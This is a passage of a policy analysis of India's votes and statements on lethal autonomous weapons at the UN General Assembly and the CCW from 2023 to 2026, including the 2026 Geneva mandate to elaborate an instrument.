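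India's submission deliberately neither endorsed nor rejected a new treaty. India wanted states to incorporate the group's existing agreements in the elements of "any possible instrument", without prejudging its nature. Israel's submission used almost the same wording to describe the group's mandate, which leaves room for anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration. India said that an agreement on reducing risks should respect national jurisdictions and capacities, and it called transparency and confidence-building measures critical. Its firmest demand was that states avoid "parallel mandates or parallel sets of rules", because these would fragment the law.

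### One forum or two

Critics of India's position say that the consensus rule in Geneva lets a few states block everyone else. Stop Killer Robots complained in October 2023 of ten years of discussions "without concrete outcomes". Egypt told the First Committee that progress was minimal because some states resisted equitable rules, believing they could keep absolute dominance in the technology. Russia's statement that day was the strongest evidence for the critics' argument. As long as Russia opposes any binding instrument, the CCW cannot adopt a protocol on LAWS, whatever India or anyone else would accept. India can therefore easily remain uncommitted on a treaty.

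Critics of the CCW also object to its membership. WILPF UK (2023), the British section of a women's peace organisation, argued that other discussions had limited which states could take part, while the Assembly is open to all. About a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW, and Indonesia welcomed the resolution as a way to bring them into the discussion. Brazil, which chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, thought the Geneva talks were more open than critics suggested, because observer states, the Red Cross and campaigners take an active part. It still voted for the resolution, hoping that a wider audience would bring fresher views.

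India argues that a forum needs the major military powers, and its 2024 submission praised the CCW for bringing together the relevant stakeholders and the legal, military and technical expertise. The reasoning is that a treaty written without those powers would not bind the states that have the weapons, as happened with landmines. Brazil told the Committee that the cluster munitions ban, also negotiated outside the CCW, still allows munitions with sophisticated mechanisms, which only a few countries with advanced defence industries manufacture. On this account, the states that negotiated the ban exempted their own products. A country worried about the technology gap has good reason to fear the same with autonomous weapons.

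India's argument is strong against negotiating a treaty without the major military powers, but much weaker against resolution 78/241. Every major military power in the CCW also sits in the General Assembly, and three of them, the United States, Britain and France, voted for the resolution. The report and debate it called for could not bind anyone or take a decision away from Geneva. Pakistan proposed that the expert group develop a CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, while other UN bodies took up military AI more broadly and avoided duplication. India's warning about fragmented rules would apply if the Assembly began to draft rules, which it had not done in 2023.

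The critics' argument also has a weakness, because the Assembly can outvote Russia but cannot make it join a treaty. A second forum can at most make refusal more awkward and give the majority somewhere to work if the Geneva talks fail. Human Rights Watch (2024), for which Wareham now spoke, wanted the December vote to lead to action on a treaty, which India hoped to prevent.

### What analysts infer about India's interests

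Analysts usually attribute India's caution to security concerns. Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by Carnegie India, call the motives they describe "probable reasons". *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the New Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, refers to the country's "unique security considerations" and says India is promoting flexible, voluntary commitments, although India's 2024 submission did not choose between voluntary and binding rules. Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) considers an outright ban unlikely to be possible and advises the government to pursue guidelines for responsible use.

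Reddy and the Observer Research Foundation had earlier suggested that India wants to catch up with more advanced states and keep its conventional superiority in the region. Both motives depend on India's own weapons programmes. The second mainly concerns Pakistan, which would gain from a ban if India is otherwise likely to build better systems. Pakistan's support for prohibitions is consistent with this, though it could also have humanitarian reasons.

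India's calculation about China is the reverse, since India is the one trying to catch up. China says it would support a treaty banning "fully autonomous" weapons when conditions are right, but only after states agree on what LAWS are. A narrow enough definition could exempt most of China's arsenal. India would therefore have reason to prefer the CCW, where China takes part and India can veto the wording. India did not give any of this as a reason for its vote. It came closest in its 2024 submission, where it remarked that states "inhabit differing security realities" but did not name a country.

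## The votes of 2024 to 2026 and the new Geneva mandate

In autumn 2024 Austria and 26 other states submitted a second draft resolution on LAWS, L.77, to the First Committee. The first, resolution 78/241, had asked for a report, and L.77 went further by providing for two days of open consultations on that report in New York in 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), these would be the first talks on the subject to include all states. India had voted against the first resolution in 2023, partly because it disliked parallel processes. L.77 created such a process, but this time India abstained.

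The Committee adopted L.77 on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December as resolution 79/62, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. India abstained again, as did China, Iran, Israel, Poland, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to the General Assembly's voting record. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Pakistan and five other South Asian states again voted yes.

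### India's objections in 2024

India's Permanent Mission to the UN explained four of the country's paragraph votes in a short statement, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024). India voted against two preambular paragraphs and abstained on two operative ones.

Preambular paragraph 2 affirmed that international law, including human rights law and international criminal law, applies to autonomous weapons systems. India had opposed a similar paragraph in 2023 without explaining why. This time it said it voted no because applying these two bodies of law is outside the First Committee's subject matter. It made the same argument that year when it abstained on a paragraph of the Arms Trade Treaty resolution, so the argument was not specific to LAWS. International criminal law, which makes individuals answerable for war crimes, was a further difficulty for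 India, which has not joined the International Criminal Court, though India's statement does not mention the court.

Preambular paragraph 4 again listed the dangers of the weapons and mentioned their impact on "global security and regional and international stability". India said it voted no because the draft broadened the subject by "referencing contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". It did not identify the concepts, but it had objected to "regional stability" in almost the same terms a year earlier.

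The abstentions on operative paragraphs 7 and 9 concerned the plan for the New York consultations. India repeated its complaint about duplicated effort and added that the expert group in Geneva was already dealing with the full range of concerns. Stop Killer Robots hoped states would use the consultations to discuss ethics and human rights, which were not the main focus in Geneva, and to prepare for treaty negotiations. India therefore had reason to expect that a second forum would both repeat the Geneva agenda and widen it.

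Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records one committee vote against preambular paragraph 2 and one against paragraph 4. Both must have been India's. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia abstained on these paragraphs but opposed ten others, including every operative paragraph from 7 to 12. Russia was trying to stop the New York process, while India withheld support from parts of it and voted against only the wording about law and regional stability.

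India gave no reason in its statement for moving from a no to an abstention, and its complaints were largely those of 2023. The text of L.77 does little to explain the change. It still referred to human rights law and regional stability, and it added criminal law and a new round of talks. The best explanation in the text is that the consultations were to take place "in full complementarity with" the Geneva group's mandate. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few "highly-militarised states", which it did not name, had forced the sponsors to narrow the draft. India may also have preferred not to vote with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia, or may have seen that its vote against the first resolution had not discouraged the sponsors.

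### What the sponsors changed in 2025

Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations in May 2025. That autumn, Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted a third draft, L.41, which had four operative paragraphs, compared with about a dozen in the 2024 draft, L.77. Several of the differences between the two drafts correspond to India's objections. The full text of L.41 is in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025).

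| Subject | 2024 text (L.77) | 2025 text (L.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Law that applies | Includes human rights law and international criminal law | Keeps human rights law, omits international criminal law |
| What the weapons may endanger | "Global security and regional and international stability" | "International peace and security" |
| Talks in New York | Two days of consultations in 2025 | Appreciation for the 2025 talks, and encouragement of "further exchanges" |
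| The Secretary-General's appeals | Urgently conclude negotiations on a binding instrument | Commence such negotiations, with a remark that the CCW's work is "moving in the right direction" |
| The Geneva group | Consultations must support its mandate | States should complete its elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |

India voted for L.41 in committee. Its Permanent Mission to the UN acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025). The table suggests which concerns it meant. The text no longer referred to regional stability, and no state voted against the new version of preambular paragraph 4. The text also did not mandate another round in New York. Stop Killer Robots regretted the lack of a mandate in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)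 and noted that the text did not specify the form or purpose of the "further exchanges".

The operative paragraphs also tied the subject more closely to the Geneva talks. One stressed the urgent need to address the weapons "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of the CCW, and to persuade more states to join the convention. The Assembly had already named the Geneva group as the main channel for action in 2023, but that did not satisfy India. The 2025 resolution differed because it did not set up anything alongside the group.

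The 2025 draft kept some of what India had disliked. Preambular paragraph 2 still affirmed that human rights law applies, and India abstained on it, repeating that the subject was outside the Committee's remit. This was the only paragraph on which its statement reported an abstention. The draft also took note of the Human Rights Council resolution that India had voted against mentioning in 2023, and most of its paragraphs still referred to "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal". India had stressed that word in 2023 but did not raise it when it voted for the 2025 draft.

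The commitment to future negotiations is harder to reconcile with India's caution. Operative paragraph 3 called on CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and five states voted against that paragraph in committee. India's statement omits the negotiations and describes the group's task as formulating elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". The group's mandate did contain those limits, but the description shows which part of the text India wanted to emphasize. Voting for the resolution did not commit India to a particular outcome, because negotiations could still produce a political declaration.

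India also had a tactical reason to support the text. The Geneva group's mandate was due to end in 2026. MP-IDSA warned that if the group failed, the question could go to a vote in the General Assembly, where supporters of prohibition might win. India could then be outside the process that wrote the rules, as it had been with landmines. The institute advised the government to use the remaining meetings to obtain a political declaration instead. A resolution asking the Geneva group to finish its work suited that strategy. India did not give this as its reason, and its statement neither asked for a declaration nor rejected a treaty.

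The Committee adopted L.41 on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that opposed the resolution or abstained. India is in neither group, so it either voted yes again or did not vote. A yes vote is much more likely because India supported the draft in committee. The United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, opposed this one along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while China abstained.

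The United States moved in the opposite direction, so India's shift to a yes vote was not part of a general shift among the major military powers. Changes in the text explain much of India's 2025 vote, as India itself said, but they do not explain its silence about the word "lethal".

### Why India rejects human rights law in armed conflict

India's statements on LAWS in 2024 and 2025 treat human rights law as a matter for another committee. India went further on L.46, a broader draft on artificial intelligence in the military domain that the First Committee voted on the same day as L.41. *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) states that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed ...". It explicitly applies this position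 to emerging technologies such as military AI.

The two bodies of law differ most sharply on when killing is lawful. Humanitarian law allows a soldier to attack an enemy fighter asleep in barracks, because the fighter is a lawful target at any time unless wounded, captured or surrendering. Human rights law ordinarily allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so police officers who found the same person asleep would have to attempt an arrest. A government that expects to use autonomous weapons against enemy forces would not want the stricter human rights standard to apply.

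Many states and courts hold that human rights law and humanitarian law both apply in war. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the right to life continues in armed conflict, but that humanitarian law determines whether a particular killing is arbitrary. On that view, a strike on a sleeping fighter would still be lawful, and human rights law would constrain India less on the battlefield than its objection implies. It would have more effect after a strike, because human rights treaties require states to offer victims an effective remedy, and human rights bodies have read them as requiring investigations into suspicious deaths. These duties matter for autonomous weapons, which may select the wrong target for reasons their operators cannot reconstruct.

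India's position covers only armed conflict, so it does not rule out applying human rights law to an autonomous weapon used by police in peacetime. But the statement makes the argument about the Committee's remit look secondary. If India rejects the obligations themselves, it would still object to the sentence in a resolution from another UN committee.

India voted for L.46 as a whole but abstained on preambular paragraph 2 and operative paragraph 1. The United Nations records a committee vote of 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Eleven states abstained on the preambular paragraph and twelve on the operative one. India voted the same way on both 2025 resolutions, supporting each as a whole and abstaining on the language on human rights.

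### The June 2026 statement and India's defence AI framework

On 15 June 2026, Charanjeet Singh, an Indian ambassador, addressed the informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva that L.46 had called for. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, he said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle". The first phrase comes almost directly from the 2018 guiding principles. The statement was more explicit than India's 2024 submission but contained little that was new.

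It also left room for a good deal of autonomy. A commander can remain responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets if the law treats launching it as the commander's decision. Singh asked for human judgement throughout a system's life, but NDTV does not report a demand that a person approve each target. On autonomous weapons in particular, he said discussions should reflect "operational realities" and respect national jurisdictions.

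Singh offered India's framework for "trustworthy AI in defence" as a model that could inform international talks, and India presented it at a side event the same day. The framework comes from the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the government's military research agency. MP-IDSA describes it as a risk-based way of assessing defence AI during research and development, built on five principles:

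- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

For a drone that recognises vehicles, reliability would mean that it can still tell a lorry from a tank in dust or snow, and security would mean that an enemy cannot easily fool it. Such tests are useful, and the 2018 scheme of human control includes them. But human control is not one of the five principles, so a system could meet all five and still choose targets without anyone's approval. MP-IDSA separately recommends that any Indian prototype of an autonomous weapon should keep a human meaningfully "in the loop".

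Singh returned to older concerns in the rest of the speech. He asked for "equitable access" to AI for developing countries and warned against rules that entrench technological divides or stigmatise the technology. He also saw a "real risk of fragmentation" in the growing number of forums, meaning the LAWS talks and initiatives by smaller groups of states. The latter include the REAIM summits on responsible military AI and an American political declaration that 58 countries had joined by the time of MP-IDSA's brief. Singh said such initiatives should "reinforce and enrich" the established processes.

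India meanwhile co-sponsored the exchanges at which he spoke and had voted for the resolution that called for them. This is consistent if military AI is a wider subject than LAWS and also covers logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. But the boundary is not very firm, and discussions of AI in targeting will often be about autonomous weapons. India seems to object less to an additional forum than to one that might write competing rules on LAWS.

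### An agreed text and another vote

The expert group's last session under the old mandate began on 31 August 2026. It overran by a day, and on Saturday 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Gill had set aside the question of a definition in 2017.

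The agreement removed one of India's main reasons for waiting, the lack of a common understanding of what LAWS are. India did not block the text, but it may not have got the definition it wanted. Its March 2025 proposal had excluded any weapon with human supervision at any step, and other governments wanted a wider scope.

Campaigners still wanted binding rules. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the "unconstrained development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons raised serious legal, ethical and humanitarian problems. Some countries were already using weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention.

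The First Committee voted on a fourth resolution in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports seven more votes in favour than in committee the year before. No available source shows how India voted or what reasons it gave. India's vote cannot be inferred from the total, because the committee majority of 161 in 2024 did not include India and the smaller majority of 156 in 2025 did. India's support for resolution 80/57 makes another yes plausible, but it had changed its vote in each of the two previous years, and its decision would have depended on the text.

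### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with the expert group's mandate about to expire. After talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years. The quoted words are those of the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, as reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

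Under the new mandate, the group is to produce an instrument, whereas before it was to produce only a set of elements from which states might later build one. Thoni expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states may use under regulation, the "two-tier approach" that the Secretary-General and many governments had supported. An autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters would be forbidden, while one that can do so only in open desert might be allowed, with limits on where and for how long it may operate.

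Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", which lets a government take part without conceding that treaty negotiations have begun. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. So the instrument could still be a protocol to the CCW or a political declaration.

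Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing". Both had wanted a clear path to a treaty, and a majority of states had come to the meeting in favour of one. The criticism is fair about the legal form, and any party can still veto the finished draft. Even so, governments that had refused in 2018 to begin drafting an instrument now agreed to do so on a two-year timetable.

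The New Indian Express' account of the conference does not mention India, and no available source records what the Indian delegation said there. India, as a party to the CCW, could have blocked the decision but did not. The terms were close to what it had asked for, because the work stays in Geneva, proceeds by consensus and does not settle the nature of the instrument in advance. Sessions are due in March and August 2027.
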